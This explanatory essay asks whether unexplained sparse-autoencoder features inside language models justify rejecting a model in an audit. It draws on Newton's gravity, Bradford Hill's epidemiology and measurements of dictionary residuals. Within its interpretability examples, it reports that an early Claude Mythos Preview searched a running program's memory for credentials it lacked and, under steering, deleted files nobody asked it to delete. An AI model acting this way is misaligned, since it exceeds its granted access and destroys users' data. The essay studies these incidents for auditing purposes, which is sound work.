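# Can unexplained internal features justify rejecting an AI model in an audit?

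## What is an unexplained feature, and what does an audit decide?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, and often of the company behind it, to judge whether people can rely on it. For the most capable models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use deep access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and measure its systems and practices against the relevant standards. That information can include the model's internals, meaning the numbers it computes between taking in a text and putting out the next word. Developers design the training process but do not write the rules behind these numbers, and in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Mechanistic interpretability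 is the research field that tries to work those mechanisms out. Its tools now let an auditor separate a model into thousands of components and test them individually, but she often still cannot say what a given component is for.

One example comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that Google released for anyone to download. Suppose an auditor splits the model's activity at layer 25, close to the output, into components. She reads the passages in which component 14325 is active and finds no common thread. The component mostly raises the probability of word fragments that were rare in the model's training data, which doesn't help her explain it either. Yet when she switches it off, the model concentrates its probability on fewer candidates for the next word.

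The auditor is imaginary, but component 14325 is real, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. The component belongs to a small group that they found hard to interpret from the text that activates them. Removing some members of this group shifted the output much more than removing randomly chosen components did, and removing 14325 had a disproportionately large effect even compared with others in the group.

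The auditor has shown that the component affects the model's answers. She must deliver a verdict without knowing what it stands for, whether it has a larger effect on texts she has not tried, or whether the developer would be alarmed to learn of it.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model cuts its input into pieces (words or parts of words) and turns each piece into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new list for each piece from the previous lists. The list for one piece at one layer is called an activation. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) examined five mid-sized models, in which an activation is either 3,584 or 4,096 numbers long, depending on the model. Anyone with full access to a model can record its activations exactly, but nothing in the numbers indicates what they mean.

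Researchers first hoped to read them one position at a time. Each position corresponds roughly to one artificial neuron, and if one neuron stood for "cat" and another for "chair", an auditor could check them one by one. But most neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A plain-language guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a small example of how this can work. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread, so that only pairs of neurons have meanings. Three neurons form only three pairs, so the scheme gains nothing at that size, but 4,096 neurons form about 8.4 million.

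The scheme works only when few concepts are active at once. If a text involves both a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, but they would also all fire for a cat and some bread, so the activation doesn't distinguish the two cases. The core of the superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers in its activation, provided that each concept comes up rarely.

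A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that an interpretability method treats as one unit. A direction is a fixed proportion among the activation numbers, and the feature's strength is how much of that proportion is present. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no satisfactory formal account of what a feature is, so when a method returns something as one unit, that does not show that the model uses it as one.

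### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The tool in the Gemma case was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Leaving out a constant offset, the result has this form:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + r

Here x is the activation, each d is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on this piece of text, and r is the residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct. Training shrinks the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. It also keeps nearly all the strengths at zero, because a sum of thousands of features would be no easier to read than the activation itself. To undo superposition, the dictionary must be much longer than the activation; Wu and Che use one with 65,536 entries. Much of the literature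 calls these entries "latents".

A small example shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of three numbers, (2, 3.8, 3.4), and a dictionary of five features, of which only two are active. Feature A has the direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 2. Feature B has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. Together they give

2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3, 4).

The residual is the difference, (0, 0.8, −0.6). No other strengths for A and B would come closer to the activation, because the residual is at right angles to both. If the model uses the residual's direction for something, that use can't be seen from A or B.

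In the example the residual accounts for one thirtieth of the activation's squared length. Real dictionaries leave a good deal more, and the leftover is not simply noise: Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, could predict about half of it from the activation by a linear formula. (The main channel running through a model's layers has the confusingly similar name "residual stream", which has nothing to do with r.)

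Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled since 2023. Astral Codex Ten reports that teams mapping the same model got different results, and that features that had looked clear turned out to be vague on closer inspection. Developers still use SAEs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained one on a middle layer of Claude Mythos Preview and described its findings in that model's 2026 system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.

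### Labels and interventions

An SAE returns a feature as an entry number and a direction. A person or another model has to write the label, a short description of what the feature seems to represent. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a common method. It gives a language model ten documents in which the feature is active, with the relevant words marked, and ten in which it is not, then prompts the model for a concise phrase that fits only the first ten.

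Such a phrase is a guess based on a sample. Wu and Che treat their own labels as hypotheses and check them against fresh examples, altered prompts and causal tests. This caution is reasonable because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that high average scores for automatic labels do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered anything the network uses in its computation.

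Even a good label of this sort describes only when a feature is active, not what effect it has. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that to find the effect, a researcher has to intervene by strengthening, weakening or removing the feature while the model runs, and measure what changes. In the example above, removing feature B means subtracting 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) from the activation, which leaves (2, 0.8, −0.6). The later layers then use this altered activation. To strengthen B, the auditor adds a further multiple of the same direction, a technique known as steering.

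She can also swap in activations from another text. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the inserted activations carry information about which country is in question. They need not carry the fact that the answer should be a city, since both prompts share that.

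A feature's label can be a poor basis for predicting what the feature causes, even when the label is not exactly wrong. In one session, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and searched a running program's memory for them. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Anthropic found that strongly amplifying this feature suppressed the search, contrary to what the label suggests, often because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. Weakening the feature also suppressed the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic interprets the feature as encoding both the risky action and a negative connotation, with the connotation having the stronger effect when the feature is strongly amplified.

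### Three meanings of "unexplained"

An explanation in interpretability has to meet a fairly demanding standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require it to be causal and falsifiable. Sharkey and colleagues count a mechanism as understood when knowledge of it helps to predict the model's behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. An auditor can fall short of this standard in three different ways, and the feature is usually called "unexplained" in each case.

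The auditor may be facing a residual, which is activity that no feature captures, so she has nothing to label. The amount of residual activity depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text mostly lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them. An auditor with the wrong dictionary could therefore miss a mechanism that a colleague with a different one finds easily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, argues more generally that a failed search for a clean feature does not prove that the model lacks the corresponding internal variable, because the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or data.

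Further training can turn a residual into features. Wu and Che build one dictionary from several reference models, apply it to a new model, and fit a second SAE to whatever that dictionary fails to reconstruct. In the three-number example, the second dictionary might contain the direction (0, 0.8, −0.6) as an entry. The auditor could then remove it or steer with it, but she would still not know what it represents, because features found this way come with no descriptions.

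An unlabelled feature is one for which nobody has a reliable label, as was true of feature 14325 when the imaginary auditor first met it. More reading will sometimes produce a label, but some features may have no fixed label to find. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found pairs of features that seem to follow whatever topics a particular text contains. One pair appeared to track casino facts against the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare against press conferences in another. The researchers steered the model towards one member of the pair or the other and used a second language model to judge which member's activating examples the output resembled. The judgement was "unclear" 4.3% of the time with examples from the same passage and 71.1% of the time with examples from other passages. The researchers could not rule out that such features stand for some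 general property too abstract to name. Either way, a label from one passage would mislead an auditor who applied it to another.

A feature of unknown origin is a different problem. The auditor has a label for the feature and has measured its effect, but cannot say how it came to have that effect or what purpose it serves. Anthropic encountered this with directions that represent moods. Steering an early version of Claude Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. Anthropic called the result somewhat unexpected and conjectured an explanation by analogy with human moods.

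Researchers in the same investigation tried to trace similar misbehaviour to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's conduct. They had difficulty attributing the changes to particular internal features, partly because the effects of individual features often shifted during that stage. Searching the training data for telltale phrases sometimes worked better. An auditor may therefore need the developer's training records to learn where a feature came from, since studying the finished model may not be enough.

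A feature can also leave one of these conditions without becoming fully explained. Sun and colleagues removed feature 14325 again, this time holding fixed the factor by which the model rescales its activations before producing output. The effect shrank, which suggests that the model uses this direction, through the rescaling step, to regulate how widely it spreads its probability. This is a plausible function for a feature whose activating text had looked meaningless, but it doesn't explain how training produced the feature.

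### The decisions open to an audit

An auditor who finds something unexplained must still choose a verdict. Brundage and colleagues focus mostly on how auditors should reach and communicate their findings. An audit of a single model has four possible outcomes.

| Decision | What happens to the model | What the auditor commits herself to |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The developer may release it as planned | The evidence is good enough for all the intended uses |
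| Approve for limited uses | The developer may release it with restrictions, for instance on customers, tools or subject areas | The evidence is good enough inside those limits |
| Hold for investigation | Release waits while someone answers a stated question | The answer could change the verdict, and someone can realistically obtain it |
| Reject | The developer may not release it in its present form | The known or suspected fault outweighs the case for release |

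In some audits, the auditor only recommends one of these, and the developer or a regulator decides. Auditors also need to distinguish holding a model from rejecting it, because a hold with no stated question and no end date keeps the model off the market just as a rejection would, without the auditor having to defend a rejection.

Approval provides less assurance than the word suggests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding and the conditions under which it is valid, and they want the finding to lapse when a key assumption no longer holds. They also sort audits into four levels by how much confidence each can support. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component in isolation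 and treats the result as if it settled the risk of the whole system. That warning applies to a single feature, which is about as small a component as an auditor could examine.

The auditor also usually does not know what fault she is looking for. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with deliberately planted behaviours, assumes this. It counts a tool's output as useful if it would steer an auditor with no prior knowledge towards the right area, and as useless if it is too generic to suggest any direction. The auditor of Gemma 2 2B had only an entry number and a shift in the spread of probabilities at first, which would give her very little to follow up.

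Two norms favor different verdicts when an auditor finds an unexplained feature. Under the presumption against rejection, an unexplained feature is not by itself a sufficient ground for rejecting a model. This norm corresponds to the unexplained-cause principle, an old rule of inductive reasoning that evidence for a cause is not defeated merely because the cause itself has no explanation. Under the opposing norm, an auditor should treat the part of a model nobody can account for as a warning sign, because the danger may be there. The LessWrong forum essay *lurking in the noise* expresses this norm as "beware the blank spots in your map".

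## Why should a cause not be rejected merely for being unexplained?

The best-known defence of the unexplained-cause principle came out of a quarrel about gravity. In the late seventeenth century most natural philosophers in Europe held, with Descartes, that bodies move one another only by contact, as the parts of a clock do. Descartes's followers explained the planets' orbits by an invisible fluid that carries the planets round in whirlpools, which they called vortices. Isaac Newton's law of universal gravitation involved no fluid and no pushing. In modern notation it reads

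F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between their centres. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

The evidence for the law was strong. Roger Cotes, who edited the 1713 second edition of Newton's *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, described one of the main tests in his preface. The Moon is about sixty times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone on the ground is, so the Earth should pull it 60², or 3,600, times more weakly. The distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, so the Moon should fall away from a straight path in one minute as far as a stone falls in one second, roughly five metres. Measurements of the Moon's orbit and pendulum experiments on Earth agree with this prediction, and Cotes concluded that the same force causes both motions.

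Neither man could say why bodies attract each other.

### The charge of occult qualities

According to *Universal Gravitation and the (Un)Intelligibility of Natural Philosophy*, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepted the inverse-square result and called it a "beautiful discovery". He objected to the further claim that all matter attracts all other matter. In his view, a body's size, shape and motion explain how it pushes its neighbours, but they give it no way to pull on something far away. In "Against Barbaric Physics", written between 1710 and 1716, he accused the Newtonians of going back to the occult qualities of medieval philosophy. By this he meant powers that people can describe only by their effects. Molière mocked such powers with the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power.

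Leibniz repeated the charge in 1716 in a letter to Newton's ally Samuel Clarke. Kochiras, in *Newton's Quandary about Action at a Distance*, quotes his complaint that Newton had revived occult qualities "under the specious name of forces". For Leibniz, either God moved the Earth towards the Sun directly, which would be a miracle, or bodies acted on each other with nothing in between, which was absurd.

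By then Newton had already published his answer in the 'General Scholium', an essay he added to the end of the 1713 edition of the *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*. He admits there that he has not been able to discover the cause of gravity's properties from the phenomena, and he declines to guess. In the 1729 English translation, he writes that "to us it is enough, that gravity does really exist", that it acts according to the laws he has given, and that it accounts for the motions of the heavenly bodies and the sea. Walsh, in *Is Newton's Explanation of Gravity a Hypothesis?*, interprets this as a policy of reasoning from effects to causes only as far as the phenomena support, which led Newton to stop at gravity.

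Newton was still interested in what caused gravity. In the early 1690s he told the clergyman Richard Bentley that it was a great absurdity to think one body could act on another across a vacuum with nothing to convey the force. Scholars disagree about what he meant. Kochiras argues that he really did not know what caused gravity, and considered several candidates, including unmediated action, without endorsing any. If that is right, Newton accepted the force even though he found the likeliest explanation hard to believe.

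*Newton's 'Principia'* reprints a rule of reasoning that Newton added in the third edition. Under this rule, investigators should treat a proposition inferred by induction as true, or very nearly true, whatever contrary hypotheses someone can imagine, until new phenomena refine it or reveal exceptions. A failed prediction would therefore count against gravity, but the lack of an explanation for its origin would not.

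Cotes, a professor of astronomy at Cambridge, was more combative. According to King's Collections' *Roger Cotes and Newton*, his preface strongly defended the theory against its Cartesian critics. He held that a cause is occult if somebody has imagined it and nobody has proved that it exists. Observation had proved that gravity exists, he argued, but the Cartesians' vortices consisted of matter that no one had ever perceived, so they were the occult causes.

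Cotes also showed how easy it is to invent an intelligible mechanism. Galileo had explained the parabolic path of a thrown stone by its weight. Cotes imagined a rival who fills the air with an undetectable fluid whose parts move along parabolas and carry the stone with them. This explanation works by contact alone, as the Cartesians wanted, but it is worthless because the rival simply gave the fluid the motion he had to explain. Cotes made a related point about clocks. Either a hanging weight or a spring can drive the hour hand, so someone who shows that a spring would produce the motion still has to look inside the clock to learn whether it contains one.

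### The argument in steps

Some critics granted that gravity exists but still wanted to expel it from philosophy because nobody had found its cause. Cotes thought this would destroy philosophy altogether. His reasoning, with some unstated steps filled in, goes as follows.

1. An investigator has good reason to believe that C causes E when she has good evidence that C exists and that E depends on it.
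2. She can have this evidence without knowing why C exists or why it acts as it does.
3. Suppose a rule forbade her to accept C until she had explained it by a further cause, B.
4. The same rule would apply to B, and then to whatever explains B.
5. The chain of explanations must stop at a cause that nobody has explained, return to a cause already in the chain, or go on for ever. In none of these cases can she satisfy the rule, so it would forbid her to accept any cause at all.
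6. People do have good reason to accept some causes.
7. The rule is therefore wrong, and the lack of an explanation for C does not by itself defeat the evidence for C.

Cotes assumed that the chain of causes ends in a simplest cause. That cause can have no mechanical explanation, because any such explanation would involve something simpler. Anyone who rejects the simplest cause for being unexplained must also reject the causes that depend on it, then the causes that depend on those, until none are left.

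The philosopher Peter Lipton described the same regress, which children discover when they answer every explanation with another "why?". In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Lipton holds that this regress is harmless. His example is that the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth because the Moon takes as long to spin once as it does to orbit the Earth. This explains why we always see the same side, even if we have no idea why the two periods match. In general, Lipton writes, we can know that C caused E without knowing what caused C.

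Lipton also considers whether it is circular to infer a cause from the effects it explains. Astronomers explain the red shift in a galaxy's light by the galaxy's motion away from us, and the red shift may be an essential part of their evidence for that motion. Lipton does not think this reasoning is viciously circular. Gravity likewise explains the orbits, which are evidence for it.

Newton had another reply available, which *Gravity, Occult Qualities, and Newton's Ontology of Powers* traces to an early manuscript. His critics explained everything by matter and motion, but they could not explain matter and motion themselves, including why bodies are impenetrable and why they keep moving when nothing pushes them. Newton thought gravity was no more mysterious than these properties, which his critics accepted.

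The regress argument defeats a demand that every cause be explained, but a critic could exempt the most basic causes and demand an explanation of the rest. Gravity might have qualified for that exemption. A feature in a language model does not, because it can be explained by the training that produced it and the surrounding network that gives it its effects, whether or not anyone has done so. An auditor could therefore ask for one further level of explanation without starting an endless regress. For features, then, the case against rejection depends on the second step of the argument, the claim that evidence for a cause is separate from an explanation of it. If the auditor switches a feature off and the output changes every time, she has evidence that the feature affects the output, and a later account of how training produced the feature would add little to that evidence.

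### Causes without mechanisms in medicine

Newton did not know what caused gravity, whereas in medicine the unknown is more often how a cause produces its effect. People exposed to something fall ill, and nobody can say how the exposure makes them ill. Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician who helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, addressed this problem in his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*. He proposed nine considerations for deciding whether an association is causal, including its strength, its consistency across studies and the results of experiments. The sixth was biological plausibility. Hill said it helps, but "this is a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what looks plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day.

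One of Hill's examples was a nineteenth-century essayist who wanted to show how silly statistical associations could be, and so imagined a traveller who caught typhus on an emigrant ship and blamed the vermin on the bodies of the sick. Lice do in fact spread typhus. Hill also cited John Snow's work on the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Snow recorded 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by a company whose water was polluted with sewage, and 5 per 10,000 houses supplied by a rival with clean water. Robert Koch did not isolate the bacterium until thirty years later. Hill thought this gap in knowledge made Snow's case harder to defend against critics but did not really weaken it.

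His most relevant example is a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. The deaths among them from 1929 to 1938 were as follows.

| Cause of death | Deaths | Deaths expected at national rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer of the lung | 16 | about 1 |
| Cancer of the nasal sinuses | 11 | a fraction of 1 |
| Cancer elsewhere in the body | 11 | 10 to 11 |
| All other causes | 67 | 72 |

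All of the excess occurred among men who worked in the chemical processes. The refinery changed some of its procedures in 1923, and none of the men who joined after that year developed nasal cancer. When Hill spoke, nobody had identified the substance responsible, but he doubted that anyone in his audience would hesitate to call the figures proof of a grave industrial hazard. The cause at the refinery was like an unlabeled feature whose effect has been measured.

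Drug regulators can also approve a drug without knowing how it works. Since 1962, US law has required manufacturers to show through adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, but not to explain why. The Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about its mechanism.

An explanation can also mislead doctors. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* recounts the prediction that oestrogens would reduce deaths from heart disease because they would lower the fats in the blood. The prediction made biological sense but was false. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites the statisticians Cox and Wermuth, who argue that a relationship predicted in advance is much more convincing than one explained afterwards, since a plausible explanation is often easy to find. Yet *Turtles all the way down* (Buis and van Roosmalen, 2021)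 observes that many epidemiologists write at length about possible mechanisms, on the assumption that having one somehow reflects on the quality of their work. An auditor who reads ten passages and then thinks of a label is in much the same position as these epidemiologists, and she should not trust a feature more merely because she could label it.

Hill did not think that mechanisms were irrelevant, however. His seventh consideration was that a causal claim should not seriously conflict with the known facts about a disease. *Protocol*, the plan for a review of evidence on face masks, gives an example from his own career. Hill ran the first randomised controlled trial of a drug, testing streptomycin against tuberculosis. The results were good, but he did not conclude from them that the drug was effective, because doctors had evidence that the bacteria could become resistant to it. *Protocol*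 also reports that he considered a trial result alone inadequate evidence that a drug had caused the benefit, which is stricter than his 1965 remark on plausibility suggests. The two positions are compatible if he distinguished between having no mechanism to offer and knowing of one that points the other way, such as resistance, which could undo the drug's benefit. Knowing something specific about a feature, for instance that it feeds into the part of the network that issues commands, would likewise give an auditor a kind of reason for doubt that a missing label does not.

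### The case for demanding an explanation

Leibniz objected to gravity as "occult" because he thought it inexplicable, not merely unexplained. According to *Universal Gravitation and the (Un)Intelligibility of Natural Philosophy*, he counted the relation between a cause A and an effect B as intelligible only if the natures of A and B explain how A gives rise to B and why something different does not arise. He did not require that anyone already have the explanation. In his *New Essays* he wrote that whenever we find a quality in a subject, we should believe that if we understood the nature of both, we would see how the quality arises from the subject. But he thought even a complete understanding of bodies would not explain attraction across empty space, so he concluded that the Newtonians could only be appealing to a miracle or an empty word.

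He also objected to the lack of evidence, writing that the Newtonians had not produced any trace of a general attraction between pieces of matter in our own region, apart from the pull towards the Earth's centre. The principle that a cause should not be rejected merely for being unexplained does not answer this objection, because it applies only to causes for which there is evidence.

Later physics supported Leibniz on the narrower question of action at a distance. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, gravity spreads at a finite speed instead of acting directly across empty space. But that theory arrived in 1915, and astronomers would have gained nothing by refusing to use Newton's law for the two centuries before it.

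Leibniz also demanded to know why something different does not arise, and this part of his demand should trouble an auditor. Someone who knows how A produces B, and why it does not produce something else, can predict what A will do in untried circumstances, while someone who has only watched A produce B must hope that new circumstances resemble the old ones. Cotes saw that his case depended on this hope. He asked who would doubt that gravity makes a stone fall in America if it makes one fall in Europe, and he called the rule behind this inference the foundation of all philosophy. The rule is good for stones but less safe for the features of Gemma 2 2B that tracked casinos in one passage and healthcare in another.

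Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that the health sciences base causal claims on evidence of physical mechanisms as well as on statistical dependence. According to Darby and Williamson, in *Imaging technology and the philosophy of causality*, the thesis is that establishing that C causes E normally requires evidence that C makes a difference to E and evidence of a mechanism linking them. Evidence of a mechanism matters because two things can be correlated without the first causing the second. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, which discusses the theory that grew out of the thesis, lists some other explanations for a correlation. The supposed effect may be the cause, or a third factor may produce both. The researchers may have selected an unrepresentative sample or kept searching until they found a correlation,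 or the result may be due to chance. Evidence of a mechanism makes these explanations less likely.

Requiring an investigator to identify the mechanism before accepting a cause would directly contradict Hill. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) calls this requirement the mechanistic stance and argues that it is bad method. The paper contrasts it with a "black box" stance, on which epidemiologists can draw causal conclusions without worrying about mechanisms. The requirement also risks a regress, because each link in a mechanism is another causal claim that would need its own mechanism.

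But Russo and Williamson (2012), in *EnviroGenomarkers*, ask only for evidence that a mechanism exists, not for knowledge of what it is. A supporter of their thesis could therefore accept Hill's verdict on the nickel refinery. The excess cancers were in the nose and lungs of men who worked in the chemical processes, which already suggests that they were breathing something in.

This weaker demand is easy to meet inside a language model. The later layers compute the output from the activation, so some mechanism must link a feature to the next word. An intervention also rules out most alternative explanations, because the auditor can run the same text through the same model twice and change only the feature. An epidemiologist cannot do this with a patient. The auditor must still ask whether removing the feature has put the model into an unnatural state that accounts for the change. Apart from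 that concern, the Russo-Williamson thesis gives her no reason to doubt that an unexplained feature has the effect she measured. It would give her a reason if she had only observed that the feature tends to be active when the model misbehaves.

### From accepting a cause to accepting a model

In the nineteenth century, about 10 per cent of women giving birth in the First Clinic of the Vienna General Hospital died of puerperal fever, compared with fewer than 4 per cent in the Second Clinic. Nobody could yet say why the First Clinic was more dangerous, but women accepted that it was and begged to be admitted to the Second. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* uses the case to show that people can be convinced of a cause while finding the explanation unsatisfying.

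The principle can therefore support rejecting a model as easily as approving it. Suppose an auditor finds an unlabeled feature, and strengthening it makes the model delete files nobody asked it to delete. The developer replies that the feature doesn't seem to mean anything, so the result is probably noise. Hill warned against this kind of response when he said of a strange association that "we must not dismiss it too light-heartedly as just too odd". The auditor should check that the effect is repeatable and that changing a random direction by the same amount does not produce it. If the effect passes both checks, she should not leave it out of her report just because the feature has no label.

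A rule against rejecting a cause merely for being unexplained does not imply a rule against rejecting a model because of an unexplained feature. Rejecting a cause means disbelieving in it, whereas rejecting a model means stopping its release, and an auditor who does that because of a feature accepts that the feature is real. In his lecture, Hill separated the question of what to believe from the question of what to do. He said that, on scientific grounds, an investigator should judge the evidence for a cause on its merits, whatever depends on the result. When she decides what to do, she may reasonably ask for more evidence before some actions than before others, partly because of the consequences of each kind of mistake.

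Accepting a model also commits the auditor to far more than accepting a cause does. She can accept that feature 14325 affects how Gemma 2 2B spreads its probability and limit that claim to the texts she has tested. But approving the model lets other people rely on all of its features together, on texts that neither she nor the developer has seen.

To get from the old principle to the presumption against rejection, one needs several further premises:

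1. The auditor may reject a model only for a fault that she has found or has good reason to suspect, and only if that fault outweighs the case for release.
2. The lack of an explanation gives her reason to suspect a fault only if unexplained features are more common, or more prominent, in faulty models than in sound ones.
3. They are not, or the difference is too small to matter.
4. She has other evidence about the model's behaviour, and it is good enough for the intended uses even though she cannot explain the feature.
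5. Neither the model nor its developer has arranged that evidence to mislead her.
6. The harm that the feature might do is not so great that she should insist on an explanation anyway.

The presumption follows from all six together. The unexplained-cause principle supports only part of the fourth, by letting the auditor count her measurements of the feature as evidence even though she cannot explain the results. Whether unexplained features are more common in faulty models is an empirical question that Newton and Hill do not help answer.

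The first premise is a choice about the burden of proof, and a reasonable person could choose differently. She might hold that the developer has to show that the model is sound, and that the auditor can withhold approval until then without suspecting a fault. An unexplained feature could then delay a release because it leaves the developer's case incomplete, even if it isn't evidence of a fault. This position is consistent with what Newton, Cotes and Lipton wrote.

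Medicine readily accepts drugs with unknown mechanisms, but it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Lithium reached American patients only after trials, though there was no agreed explanation of how it worked. A developer who cites such drugs to defend an unexplained feature should therefore expect the auditor to ask for the equivalent of those trials, namely tests of the whole model under the conditions in which people will use it. Regulators also approve a drug only for particular medical conditions and doses. Lithium's effective dose is close to its toxic dose, so doctors, who cannot say exactly how it works, check the level in their patients' blood for as long as they prescribe it.

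## How much of an ordinary model is unexplained?

To judge whether an unexplained feature is evidence of a problem, an auditor needs a base rate: how much remains unexplained in models with no suspected problems. If unexplained features are common in those models, finding one is weak evidence, just as a headache is weak evidence of a brain tumour because so many people without tumours have headaches.

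Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Anthropic's researchers searched the model with a dictionary of 34 million features but found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* notes (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025). The model must represent the other boroughs somehow, and there is no reason to think that those representations are harmful.

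### Two measures of the gap

The usual measure of what a dictionary misses is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = Var(r) / Var(x)

Var(x) is the variance of each number in the activation across many pieces of text, summed over all the numbers, and Var(r) is the same sum for the residual. If the activations have a total variance of 30 and the residuals a total variance of 6, the FVU is 6/30, or 20%.

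A second measure concerns prediction. Researchers replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the later layers finish the computation, and check how much worse the model predicts text. They score it by cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, averaged over the text. O'Neill and colleagues turn this into a percentage by comparing the reconstruction with a much cruder replacement, an activation of all zeros:

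loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

Suppose the loss is 2.5 for the intact model, 2.7 with the reconstruction and 12.5 with zeros. The SAE then recovers 98% of the loss, but almost any reconstruction would score well on this measure because zeros wreck the model. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the rise from 2.5 to 2.7 means that the model assigns about 18% less probability to the correct continuation, on a geometric average.

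The two measures can disagree because variance weights each part of an activation by its size, whereas the loss depends on how the later layers use it. The residual in the three-number example was small, but if its direction determined whether the model refused a request, losing it would have a disproportionately large effect. A dictionary could also miss a large part of an activation that the later layers don't use, and the model's predictions would barely change.

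Researchers have disagreed about how much residuals harm a model's predictions relative to their size. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions hurt predictions more than random changes of the same size did. Two later studies found no such excess when the comparison changes followed the difference between two real activations instead of an arbitrary direction. This suggests that models are especially sensitive to the ways their own activations vary, and that an SAE's errors are partly of that kind.

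Both measures are also averages over ordinary text. If a feature matters in one passage in a million, a dictionary can omit it and score almost as well. A low FVU is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary has captured rare behaviour, which may be what the auditor cares about most.

### What the 2024 dictionaries left out

In October 2024, Engels and colleagues studied the residual itself. They used two versions of Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1, with dictionaries other researchers had published for them. They ran 300 passages through the models and discarded the first 200 positions in each, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations.

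They first tested whether an activation predicts the size of its own residual. They fitted a linear formula, meaning a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, to 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. In the abstract, they report that the formula predicts over 90% of the residual's size. Across all the models, layers and dictionaries, it accounted for between 70% and 95% of the variation in the residual's squared length.

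Engels and colleagues then tried the harder task of predicting every number in the residual. A linear formula could predict about half of it, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% and fell as the dictionaries grew. The predicted residual had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation. The similarity would have been close to 1 if the formula had only been correcting the length of the SAE reconstructions, which tend to be about 10% too short. They concluded that the dictionaries were mostly failing to learn some large, regular parts of the activation.

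The finding shows that the half of the residual a formula can predict has a simple mathematical relation to the activation, so a better dictionary might be able to break it down into ordinary features. That half is still unexplained, because nobody knows what it represents.

The other part, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, may not shrink as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers, its share of the variance stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, when the number of features active at once stayed the same. Engels and colleagues hypothesise that this would continue with still larger dictionaries. In other layers the share fell somewhat, so the plateau may not be general.

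They also trained new SAEs on the two parts separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower in an automatic test of their labels. These differences are modest, and the plateau is better evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of what they added. They had little success in shrinking the nonlinear part. A better method of choosing the feature strengths reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear share almost unchanged. Reconstructions from components earlier in the model accounted for at most about 10% of the total residual.

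### Have newer methods closed the gap?

One way to reduce the residual is to train the dictionary on a narrower range of text. O'Neill and colleagues at Parsed, a London company, trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models using only medical text, about 195,000 examples. Their dictionaries were the same size as Google's published general-purpose ones but explained about 15 to 20% more variance. No dictionary can explain more than 100% of the variance, so this improvement implies that the general-purpose dictionaries left at least 13% unexplained in this comparison.

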